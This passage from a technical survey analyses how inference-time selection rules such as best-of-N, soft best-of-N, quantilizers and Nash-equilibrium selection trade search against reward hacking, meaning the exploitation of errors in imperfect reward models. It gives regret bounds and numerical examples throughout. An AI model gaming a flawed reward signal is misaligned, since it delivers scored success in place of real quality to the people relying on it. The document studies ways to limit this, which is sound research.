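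Aminian and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that soft selection reduces reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor. Their analysis assumes that both the scores and the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the base model's responses. Converting scores to percentiles spreads them evenly and keeps harmless rescaling from counting as error. But a true reward that is always 0 or 1 can't be spread evenly, so the assumption excludes problems marked right or wrong.

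### Noise that also protects privacy

Jain and colleagues arrive at the same rule while trying to protect privacy. Reward models learn from people's recorded preferences, and someone who repeatedly queries a best-of-N system might be able to tell whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Their private best-of-N adds random Gumbel noise to every score and returns the response with the highest noisy score. Each response then has exactly the same probability of being selected as under soft best-of-N, with $\beta$ equal to the scale of the noise.

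The formula implies a privacy guarantee called differential privacy. If one person's data can change any score by at most $\Delta$, the numerator and denominator each change by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so no response's probability changes by a factor of more than $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$. The exponent $2\Delta/\beta$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy.

Jain and colleagues also bound the regret of private best-of-N by the same three terms as for the chi-squared rule, $\beta C$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/\beta$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$, plus a term that shrinks with more draws. The best noise scale is again $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt{C}$. They call privacy "free" when it requires no more noise than this. In their example, with $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.35$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, privacy is free for any privacy budget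 above 0.8.

However, more accurate reward models tolerate less noise. With an error of 0.01, $C = 100$ and the same $\Delta$, the free budget starts at 200, which lets one person's data change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{200}$, too much to protect anyone. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theorem also needs on the order of $e^{1/\beta}$ draws, which is $e^{1000}$ at the best noise scale for these numbers, 0.001.

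The theorem also assumes that the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution, and its proof treats them as independent of the true reward. These assumptions allow a rule with a KL penalty to match the best possible order, even though KL penalties fail in the worst case. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the term for reward hacking can be much larger under other kinds of error.

The two rules also differ in their hacking gap, which is how much each rule overrates the response it selects. When errors are normally distributed, the gap for best-of-N is at most of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{\log N}$, while the gap for private best-of-N approaches the fixed value $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/\beta$ as $N$ grows. If true rewards are bounded, the best-of-N gap does grow at the rate $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{\log N}$, because the highest score in the batch is at least as large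 as the largest error.

For realistic batches, the fixed value can be the larger of the two. With an error of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.001$, the fixed value is 0.1. The largest of $N$ normal errors averages at most $0.01\sqrt{2 \log N}$, which doesn't reach 0.1 until $N$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

Jain and colleagues infer from the growing gap that private best-of-N eventually achieves a higher true reward than best-of-N. This doesn't follow under their assumptions. When errors are normal and independent of quality, a response with a higher score has a higher expected true reward, so no rule that uses only the scores can do better on average than picking the top score, at any $N$.

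Experiments with private best-of-N do show an advantage, since real reward models make more harmful errors. The experiments used 4,096 responses per problem from Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.2% relative to a single draw. The noise in private best-of-N prevented this loss but left almost no gain, raising accuracy by 0.3% with an uncertainty of 0.9. With the reward model that gave the best results, best-of-N raised accuracy by 7.6% and private best-of-N raised it by 6.9%.

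A second rule in the paper adds noise to the chi-squared rule, which lets one set the penalty and the privacy separately. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 + \sigma)}$ for rewards between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the total noise. With the shared numbers, a noise level of 0.0001 raises the bound only from 0.1 to 0.14, but 0.01 raises it to 1, the whole reward range. In the GSM8K test, this rule gained 0.8% with the weakest reward model and 7.5% with the one that gave the best results.

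### Best-of-Tails

Soft best-of-N is greedier than the chi-squared rule when high scores are rare, and Hsu and colleagues propose choosing between the two for each prompt. Their rule, Best-of-Tails, uses the quantity $\kappa$ introduced earlier, which is large when many responses score close to the maximum. They call this a heavy tail, although the phrase more often refers to rare, extreme values. The steps are:

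1. Draw $N$ responses and rescale their scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate $\kappa$ from the top $K$ scores, where $K$ is about $\sqrt{N}$.
3. Set $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa + \kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is a constant.
4. Pick a response at random, with weights $\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\hat r(y)/\beta\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$.

The estimate in step 2 compares how far the top scores are from the maximum. If $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score, then

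$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}.$$

Suppose $K = 2$ and the top three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96. The distances from 1 are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and $\hat\kappa$ is about 1.04. If the top three scores on a second prompt are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, $\hat\kappa$ is about 0.09. With $\kappa_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is 1.91 for the first prompt and 1.48 for the second, so the rule is more cautious on the first.

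The parameter $\alpha$ comes from the Tsallis divergence, $(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^\alpha] - 1)/(\alpha - 1)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence approaches the KL divergence and the weights approach those of soft best-of-N. At $\alpha = 2$, the divergence equals the chi-squared divergence, but the weights differ from those of the chi-squared rule because the formula again omits the offset that makes the density ratios average 1. For the earlier scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the formula at $\alpha = 2$ gives the top response at most 45% of the probability, however small $\beta$ is, while the exact chi-squared rule picks that response every time at $\beta = 0.05$.

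Hsu and colleagues justify the switch with a stand-in for regret, which adds the chance of a sampling failure to the worst-case error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C_\pi}$ and subtracts the gain in score. Their expansions of it favour $\alpha$ near 2 for very large $\kappa$ and near 1 for very small $\kappa$. The preference can be slight. For small $\kappa$, the stand-in's values at the two settings differ by about $2\kappa^3/\beta^2$, which is 0.002 for $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. The formula for $\alpha$ in step 3 is a heuristic with no regret guarantee of its own.

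Hsu and colleagues used three base models, four reward models and the same kinds of arithmetic, multiple-choice and mathematics problems as the chi-squared tests, with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. As $N$ grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while the chi-squared rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared rule and did not decline. But if they ran the chi-squared rule without the offset, their version was much more cautious than the original, which could explain why it levelled off.

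They set $\kappa_0$ to the median estimate across prompts, which needs no labels, but $\beta$ still needs tuning. They warn that the estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than about 50 responses and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters. Problems with right and wrong answers can easily produce such clusters.

### The rules compared

The tests in this table used different models and settings, so the last column compares each rule only with best-of-N.

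| Rule | Protection | What to set | Guarantee | Result against best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Beats best-of-N for large $N$ in a linear, Gaussian setting | GSM8K, $N = 512$: 81.1% against 71.5% |
| Best-of-Majority | Discards infrequent answers | Threshold $\alpha$, which depends on $C$ | Best possible order for a single best answer that repeats | AIME24, $N$ from 200 to 2,000: more accurate (curves only) |
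| Soft best-of-N, including the private version | Picks at random, favouring high scores | $\beta$, or the noise scale | Best possible order for normal errors and exponentially many draws | GSM8K, $N = 4{,}096$, weakest reward model: +0.3% against −5.2% |
| Best-of-Tails | Less greedy when many scores are near the maximum | $\beta$, $\kappa_0$ and $K$ | None for the full rule | $N$ up to 1,024: avoids the decline (curves only) |

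## Does the verdict change when success means winning comparisons?

The case against best-of-N so far rests on expected true reward. Sriraman and Block instead judge best-of-N by how often the selected response would beat another in a pairwise comparison, and they find it close to optimal.

### Ranks in place of rewards

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))})$. It takes far fewer comparisons to learn which of two responses scores higher than to learn by how much. If the scores differ by 10, a handful of comparisons is enough to show which response is better, but the worse one wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so even thousands barely distinguish a gap of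 10 from one of 12.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so Sriraman and Block measure both success and error by order. The win rate of a distribution $\pi$ against a fresh response from the base model is

$$W(\pi) = \Pr\left[r^*(y) > r^*(y')\right] + \frac{1}{2}\Pr\left[r^*(y) = r^*(y')\right], \qquad y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The base model's own win rate is one half. Win-rate regret is the comparator's win rate minus the selection rule's, $W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi)$. If no two responses tie, a single response's win rate is its percentile in true quality among the base model's responses.

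The matching measure of the reward model is the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. For two independent responses from the base model, let $\phi_r(y, y')$ be 1 if $r$ ranks $y$ higher, 0 if it ranks $y'$ higher and one half if they tie. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left|\phi_{\hat r}(y, y') - \phi_{r^*}(y, y')\right|.$$

Without ties, this is simply the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order.

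Neither the pairwise error nor the squared error bounds the other. A reward model that doubles every true reward has zero pairwise error, but its squared error can be large. Now suppose 90% of responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.005, the rest have true reward 1, and the reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, but it misorders about 20% of pairs. Picking the wrong response from one of those pairs lowers the true reward by at most 0.005.

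*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives another argument for using win rate. It proves that every evaluation outside the win-rate family conflicts either with people's preferences or with how often the language model produces each response. Average reward is equivalent to a transformed win rate if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but real preferences need not follow that model. This argument concerns what preference data alone can support, and someone who knows the value of each response, in money or lives saved, has more information.

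### Best-of-N with a tuned N

If a selection rule makes no response more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the base model, it makes pairs that the reward model misorders at most $M$ times as common. Its win rate according to the reward model therefore differs from its real win rate by at most $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. Best-of-N makes no response more than $N$ times as likely, so its difference is at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

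The rest of the proof follows the earlier comparison with truncated rejection sampling. Truncating the comparator at a density ratio of $M$ costs its excess mass $E_M$, the part of its probability above $M$ times the base model's. As before, $M$ can be as large as $N$ divided by a logarithm. Up to logarithms, Sriraman and Block therefore obtain

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_N.$$

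The first term is the regret from reward hacking, and the second is the regret from searching too little. If we know only the coverage coefficient $C$, we can bound the excess mass by $C/N$. The best choice is then $N = \sqrt{C/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$.

No rule can do much better in the worst case. Sriraman and Block prove that, for any selection rule and any error level $\varepsilon$ below one half, there are a true reward, a reward model with pairwise error at most $\varepsilon$, and a comparator for which

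$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{6}\,\inf_{M \ge 1}\left\{M\varepsilon + E_M\right\}.$$

In the proof, the reward model gives every response the same score. The rule's density ratios to the base model average 1, so at least half of the base model's probability lies on responses that the rule makes at most twice as likely. From these responses, choose a set with total probability $\varepsilon$ under the base model, and let its members be worth 1 and all other responses 0. The reward model's pairwise error is then $\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)$. A comparator that makes the set 100 times as likely returns a good response with probability $100\varepsilon$, while the rule returns one with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these probabilities are 10% and at most 0.2%. The win-rate regret is half the difference, or at least 0.049.

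The theorem requires a base model that gives no single response positive probability, so that a set of responses can have any total probability from 0 to 1. No language model meets this condition exactly, but one that spreads its probability over many long responses comes close.

Near-optimality still depends on choosing $N$ well, which requires knowing the pairwise error and the excess mass. At a fixed error, the bound gets worse as $N$ grows, as it does for expected reward. A single draw from the base model never has win-rate regret above one half, so the bound must be below one half to guarantee anything better. If the reward model misorders one pair in ten, the first term alone reaches one half at $N = 5$.

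### Why the hard cases lose their force

For expected reward, the hard cases for best-of-N include those where rare responses account for most of the value. Sriraman and Block point out that such responses hardly affect a win rate, because a win counts the same no matter how much better the winning response is.

The earlier ladder of quality levels, where each further level is half as likely for the comparator and a quarter as likely for the base model, shows how far the two standards can diverge. Let responses at level 7 and above be worth 1, and let the value of the lower levels rise from 0 to 0.001. With a perfect scorer and 32 draws, the two compare as follows:

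| | Comparator | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of level 7 or above | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Expected true reward | about 0.016 | below 0.009 |
| Win rate against the base model | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The comparator earns nearly twice as much reward because it finds the valuable responses twice as often. It also returns a level-1 response half the time, so it loses many comparisons but almost no reward.

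The effect depends on reward differences among the ordinary responses. If every response below level 7 had a reward of 0, those responses would all tie, and best-of-N would trail the comparator by half as much in win rate as in expected reward. When answers are either right or wrong, the gap in win rate is always half the gap in expected reward.

How each measure counts errors also matters. Under squared error, halving the size of an error lets it affect four times as many responses without changing the total. In the earlier trap for best-of-N, 0.3% of responses are overrated by 0.18, yet the reward-model error is only 0.01. Pairwise error counts a reversed pair in full however small the gap, so it is 0.006 in that example. With 1,000 draws, best-of-N still selects an overrated response and loses nearly half the comparisons it would otherwise win, but one can tell in advance that this $N$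 is far too large because the term $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 6.

The verdict is also better because the harm from pairwise error depends on the largest density ratio, which $N$ directly limits. Under squared error, it depends on the average ratio, which a more careful rule can keep low even with a large batch.

### Choosing from the top fraction

To stop the decline at large $N$, Sriraman and Block separate the search from the limit on density ratios. They start from the objective

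$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(y)\right] - R_{\max}\, E_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which penalises excess mass. Scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so moving a little probability from one response to another raises the expected score by at most $R_{\max}$ per unit moved. If the second response is already at its limit of $M$ times the base probability, the move also costs $R_{\max}$ per unit. Exceeding the limit therefore never pays, and the penalty works as a hard cap.

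Under a cap of $M$, the rule with the highest expected score gives the top-scoring responses $M$ times their base probability until the total reaches 1. These responses make up the top $1/M$ of the base model's distribution, so the rule samples from the base model restricted to that fraction.

The practical version draws $N$ responses and returns one at random from the $N/M$ (rounded up) with the highest scores. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $M = 100$, it picks from the top 100. When $N$ is no larger than $M$, only the top response qualifies, so the rule is the same as best-of-N.

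Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the same kind of choice a decade earlier and called an agent that makes it a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she was worried about agents that maximise a goal their operators specified incompletely, such as one that makes money on the stock market even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top $1/M$ of ordinary actions, so no harmful action becomes more than $M$ times as likely as it was before.

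For win-rate regret, the top-fraction rule satisfies

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; E_M + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The excess mass is what the comparator loses under the cap. The middle term is the loss from misordered pairs, and it now depends on $M$ instead of $N$. The last term arises because a finite batch only approximates the top fraction of the full distribution. When the reward model's ranking determines the winner, the ideal rule has a win rate of $1 - 1/(2M)$, and the version with $N$ draws has a win rate within $1/(N+1)$ of that.

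With $M = 100$, a pairwise error of 0.001, no excess mass and 10,000 draws, the terms are 0 for excess mass, 0.1 for pairwise error and 0.0001 for the limited number of draws. They total about 0.1, though the constants in the proof can double this. A natural comparator with no excess mass at $M = 100$ consists of the truly best 1% of responses and has a win rate of 0.995. More draws barely change the guarantee because they shrink only the 0.0001 term. For best-of-N, the pairwise error term at 10,000 draws is 10, which is too large to guarantee anything.

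In the earlier example where one response in 10,000 is worthless but scores highest, the top-fraction rule with $M = 100$ returns a worthless response about 1% of the time, however large the batch. Performance falls slightly as $N$ rises from 1 to 100, where the rule is identical to best-of-N, and then levels off.

The rule needs no rejection sampling or estimate of $\lambda$, but someone still has to choose $M$. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain dominant where protection at large $N$ isn't required. They report no experiments and warn that their rule may be too conservative in practice.

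### A different reference response

Evaluations often compare a model's responses with those of a strong outside reference model such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case if no response is more than $L$ times as likely under the reference model as under the base model. For the top-fraction rule, the first two terms grow by a factor of $L$ and the last term becomes $\sqrt{M/N}$. With the numbers above and $L = 2$, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

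When two separately trained models write long responses, $L$ is likely to be enormous, because small differences at each token multiply. The guarantee therefore fits a comparison with the base model much better than the comparisons developers usually report.

### Where the chi-squared rule falls behind

Sriraman and Block also prove that, for any factor $c$, there is a problem on which the chi-squared rule, even with the best penalty $\beta$, has at least $c$ times the win-rate regret of the top-fraction rule. Their construction has many ordinary responses, a few good ones, and an even rarer kind that scores highest but is the worst. The following numbers fit this construction.

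| | Ordinary | Good | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Score | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-fraction rule, $M = 100$ | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| Chi-squared rule, best $\beta$ | 0 | 83% | 17% |

The reward model misorders only about 0.02% of pairs, because it makes mistakes only on pairs that include the trap. The top-fraction rule treats everything in the top 1% alike and has a win rate of 0.985. The chi-squared rule weights responses by how far their scores exceed a threshold, so it makes the trap about 1,700 times as likely as before and has a win rate of 0.83. The ratio between the two regrets grows without limit as the good responses' score falls and the trap becomes rarer.

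The top-fraction rule also depends on its setting here. Its win rate is 0.90 with $M = 1{,}000$ and 0.54 with $M = 10$.

This example doesn't contradict the chi-squared rule's guarantee on expected reward. The scores are wrong by 0.5 on ordinary responses and 0.95 on good ones, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.5, which is too large for the guarantee to be informative. The example shows how a rule can fail when it relies on the sizes of scores but only their order is accurate. Replacing each score with its percentile before applying the chi-squared rule fixes the problem in this case. At $\beta = 0.005$, the modified rule returns the trap 1% of the time, the same as the top-fraction rule.

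### What a win rate leaves out

Win rate doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about expected reward when rewards have no upper limit. The problem can be severe even for rewards between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true reward rises with quality from 0 to 0.1 over the bottom 99.9% of responses, and the top 0.1% have a true reward of about 1. The reward model scores every response at most 0.1 and ranks responses correctly except within the top 1%, where it reverses the order. A pair is misordered only if both responses are in that top 1%, so the pairwise error is $0.01^2$, or 0.0001. The comparator is the best 0.1% of responses.

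Best-of-N with 1,000 draws nearly always returns a response from the lower end of the top 1%. Its win rate is 0.991, close to the comparator's 0.9995, but its expected true reward is only about 0.1, compared with 1 for the comparator. The top-fraction rule with $M = 100$ picks at random from the whole top 1%, and its expected reward is still only 0.19.

Squared error does reflect the problem. The reward model is wrong by 0.9 on 0.1% of responses, so $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is about 0.028. The comparator's coverage coefficient $C$ is 1,000, so $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$ is 0.9, which is the actual loss.

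The choice between the two standards therefore depends on the task. If users want a response they like better, a win rate of 0.991 is excellent. But if the model is proposing drug molecules and one in 1,000 works, a rule can win nearly every comparison without ever selecting a working molecule.

### Preferences with no single ranking

Win rate as defined above still assumes a true reward that ranks all responses. A group's preferences may not form a ranking even if each member's do. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle.

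*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) treats selection in such cases as a game. Let $P^*(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a random person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Two players each choose a distribution over responses, and each wants its response to be preferred. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own distribution. The equilibrium distribution wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In the three-way cycle, it returns each response a third of the time.

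The measure of failure is the duality gap. Because the game is symmetric, it reduces to

$$2\max_{y} P^*(y \succ \hat\pi) - 1,$$

where $P^*(y \succ \hat\pi)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to a response from the rule. The gap is zero at the equilibrium. A rule that always returns A loses to C two-thirds of the time, so its gap is one third.

The selection rule can't observe $P^*$, and uses a learned preference model $\hat P$ that compares two responses at a time. The first of the two algorithms, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

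1. Draw $N$ responses from the base model.
2. Use $\hat P$ to estimate the preference between every pair.
3. Find the equilibrium of the game restricted to these $N$ responses, by linear programming.
4. Return a response at random according to the equilibrium probabilities.

For 64 responses, step 2 takes 2,016 comparisons, where best-of-N needs 64 scores.

The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated play. It starts with equal weights on the $N$ responses. In each round, it estimates how often each response would beat the current mixture and raises the weights of those that do well, with a KL penalty to keep each step small. It makes two linked updates per round, which speeds up convergence, and returns the average mixture across all rounds. It needs the same pairwise comparisons as the linear program but scales better with $N$ once they are available.

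### A rate that depends on the rarest response

Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of $\hat P$ over pairs of responses drawn independently from the base model. Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap by $3\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$ for Best-of-Nash and $5\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$ for Nash Mirror Descent, where

$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

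is the largest coverage coefficient of any distribution. Both bounds require $N \ge 4\,C_{\text{uni}}\log(2/\varepsilon)$.

The rate grows linearly with coverage, while the rate for scalar rewards grows with its square root, because a comparison involves two responses. Each response contributes a density ratio, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}\sqrt{C_{\pi'}}$, which is at most $\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$. The coefficient $C_{\text{uni}}$ is a maximum over all distributions because the opponent may choose any of them.

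A lower bound of $\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}/(2\sqrt 2)$ shows that the rate is tight. The bound uses a base model with $K$ equally likely responses, so $C_{\text{uni}} = K$. Any particular ordered pair is drawn with probability $1/K^2$, so a large error on that pair has little effect on the average error. The preference model slightly favours one response over all the others. That response is actually the best in one case and loses to a particular rival in another, and no selection rule can distinguish the two cases.

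The maximum in $C_{\text{uni}}$ has a simple value. For any distribution $\pi$,

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\min_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

and a distribution that always returns the base model's least likely response reaches the limit. So $C_{\text{uni}}$ is one over the smallest response probability. It is also at least the number of possible responses, since the least likely of $K$ responses has a probability of at most $1/K$.

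The guarantee can therefore be useful when there are few possible responses. With 10 equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, Best-of-Nash needs 212 draws and its gap is at most 0.3. With 100 such responses, the bound is 3, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

For text, the numbers become absurd. A model that chooses between just two equally likely tokens at each of 100 positions has $2^{100}$ possible responses, so $C_{\text{uni}}$ is about $10^{30}$. A real model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 100 positions, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is at least $10^{469}$. Neither the error nor the number of draws could ever meet the theorem's requirements. (In Sriraman and Block's lower bound, where no single response has positive probability, $C_{\text{uni}}$ would be infinite.)

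Much of this comes from allowing every possible opponent, including one that always returns a string the base model would almost never write. If we restrict both players to distributions with a coverage coefficient of at most $C$ and allow unlimited draws, the same Cauchy–Schwarz step bounds the duality gap against those opponents by $2\varepsilon C$, whatever the length of the text. Hosseini and colleagues don't analyse this restricted version.

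Their experiments are also far from meeting the theorem's conditions. They used 64 draws per prompt. At an error of 0.01, that meets the sample requirement only if the base model has at most three possible responses. The base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and another language model judged its responses against reference answers on 100 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates in percent. Borda best-of-N returns the response with the highest average estimated preference over the rest of the batch.

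| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

All three rules improve greatly on a single draw, but with 100 prompts the differences between them are too small to rank them reliably. Cycles at the top seem uncommon in these data. In 73.8% of the batches that Hosseini and colleagues checked, the Borda winner beat every other response head to head according to the preference model. In those batches, the equilibrium always returns the same response as the Borda rule.

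A separate test on HelpSteer2 with 128 draws compared a scalar reward model and a pairwise preference model trained on the same data. Best-of-N with the scalar model had a win rate of 64%, and Best-of-Nash with the pairwise model had 68%. That test changed both the model and the selection rule, so it doesn't show how much of the four-point gain came from the equilibrium.

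## Which assumptions do the limits depend on?

So far, the selection rule has scored only complete responses from a fixed base model, using a reward model with a known average error. The bounds also allow for the most harmful errors consistent with that average. Dropping these conditions mostly changes how much computation it takes to find good responses. The regret from reward-model errors is harder to remove.

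### Scoring only complete responses

Suppose a base model chooses each of 100 tokens from two equally likely options. A comparator that always gives one particular response has a density ratio of 2 for each token but $2^{100}$ for the whole response.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sequence-level coverage from token-level coverage. Sequence-level coverage is the largest density ratio of any complete response, $C_\infty$. Token-level coverage is the largest ratio for any single next token, given the tokens before it. If a response has $H$ tokens and the ratio for each is at most 2, the sequence-level ratio can be as high as $2^H$.

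In the worst case, a method that scores only complete responses must score a number of them proportional to the sequence-level ratio. For any $C$ up to $2^H$, the proof uses a hidden random set of good responses with a total base probability of $10/C$. The target distribution gives this set at least 90% of its probability. A method that scores $C/40$ responses finds a good one at most a quarter of the time, even if it can choose which responses to score. If it finds none, it can't distinguish this case from one with no good responses.

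Scoring partial responses can remove the exponential dependence on $H$. For a task with right and wrong answers, the ideal score is the probability that the base model will finish correctly from that point. A method can then choose each token with probability proportional to its base probability times the score of the response through that token. If the scores are exact, the result follows the same distribution as the base model's correct responses. Ignoring logarithms, the computation required is about $H$ times the token-level ratio, or 200 in the example above.

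Small errors in these scores can compound. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model picks each of $H$ letters uniformly from a, b and c, and a response is good if it contains no c. A partial response of $h$ letters has a $(2/3)^{H-h}$ chance of becoming a good response if it contains no c, and no chance if it does. With exact scores, the method correctly picks a or b with equal probability at every position. For 100 letters this takes about 150 tries, while drawing complete responses until one is good takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ draws.

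If the score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is "a", the method picks "a" 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.19 for responses of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. The responses still never contain "c", so the error reduces their variety without lowering the reward.

A second example from the same paper does lose reward. Each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the target distribution picks 1 about 73% of the time. If every score arrives one token late, the scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, but both options get the same score, so the method samples from the base model and only 50% of the tokens are 1s.

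*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) proves exponential lower bounds on running time that apply even when partial responses are scored. It measures the error in these scores by their consistency. Scores are consistent if each partial response's score equals the average score after the base model takes one more step. If scores can change by a factor of $L$ at each of $T$ steps and need not be consistent, any method needs time of order $L^{2T/3}$ in the worst case to come within a distance of 1/3 of the target. If they are consistent to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the bound falls to $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$. With $L = 2$ and 100 steps, the first bound is about $10^{20}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second is about 570 for 100 steps and $4 \times 10^{27}$ for 1,000.

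The exponential disappears when $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/T$, because the errors then multiply to at most a constant factor over the whole response. For example, $(1 + 1/T)^T$ is always below 2.72. A larger error per step does not always produce a large total error. In the three-letter example, the scores are inconsistent by about 5% at every step, but no score is more than 10% too high.

Two kinds of algorithm take advantage of this. The one by Rohatgi and colleagues deletes its latest token with a probability that depends on the current score. If the partial scores are within a constant factor of the truth and the scores of complete responses are exact, the output comes as close to the target as desired in about $H^3$ steps, ignoring logarithms, which is a million steps for 100 letters. The other kind, sequential Monte Carlo, extends many partial responses in parallel and copies the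 promising ones. Zhu and Lu prove that it needs a polynomial amount of computation when the inconsistency is of order $1/T$.

Errors don't compound when the scores are perfectly consistent, meaning that the partial scores follow exactly from the final score. For example, if the final score is 10% too high for responses that end in the letter a, only the last letter is biased, and the distance from the correct distribution is 0.024 at any length. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains why partial scores derived from a trained language model, which are consistent by construction, seem to guide generation better than separately trained ones.

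Partial scores computed from the reward model don't lower the limit on regret, because a rule with unlimited draws could compute them itself, and the lower bound already covers that rule. Token-level coverage also can't replace $C$ when converting the base model's average error into the comparator's. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, here with 40 binary tokens, only responses that start with 20 zeros have any value, and one hidden continuation makes up half of the target distribution. The scores treat all continuations alike. No token's density ratio exceeds 2, and the base model starts with 20 zeros only about once in a million draws, so the average error over its responses is tiny. But for some choice of the hidden continuation, any method that relies on these scores finds it at most about once in a million attempts.

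### Keeping the base model fixed

No rule that selects from $N$ draws can make a response more than $N$ times as likely as it is in a single draw. Training can exceed this limit, and its effects can carry over from one prompt to another. The resources training needs can still depend heavily on how often the base model succeeds.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give responses that earn a reward. In its setting, each prompt has one correct response of $H$ tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of $K$. The model is a linear layer on fixed features, and some setting of its weights scores every correct token above the alternatives by a margin $\gamma$. A checker marks complete responses as right or wrong.

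If the base model gives the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$, a suitable training method brings the error down to $\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

checks, ignoring logarithms. Here $1/\alpha$ is the coverage coefficient of a comparator that always gives the correct response. To reach an average error of $\varepsilon$ over all prompts, one can neglect the hardest share $\varepsilon$ of them, so the relevant $\alpha$ is the base model's success rate on the hardest prompt that remains. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this rate the likelihood quantile.

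For example, let $K = 10$ and $H = 20$, and suppose the base model succeeds 1% of the time on 99% of prompts and does no better than random guessing on the rest. Reaching an average error of 2% takes on the order of $150/\gamma^2$ checks, but reaching an error below 1% can take $10^{20}/\gamma^2$. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no other method of training on complete-response rewards avoids this base model barrier.

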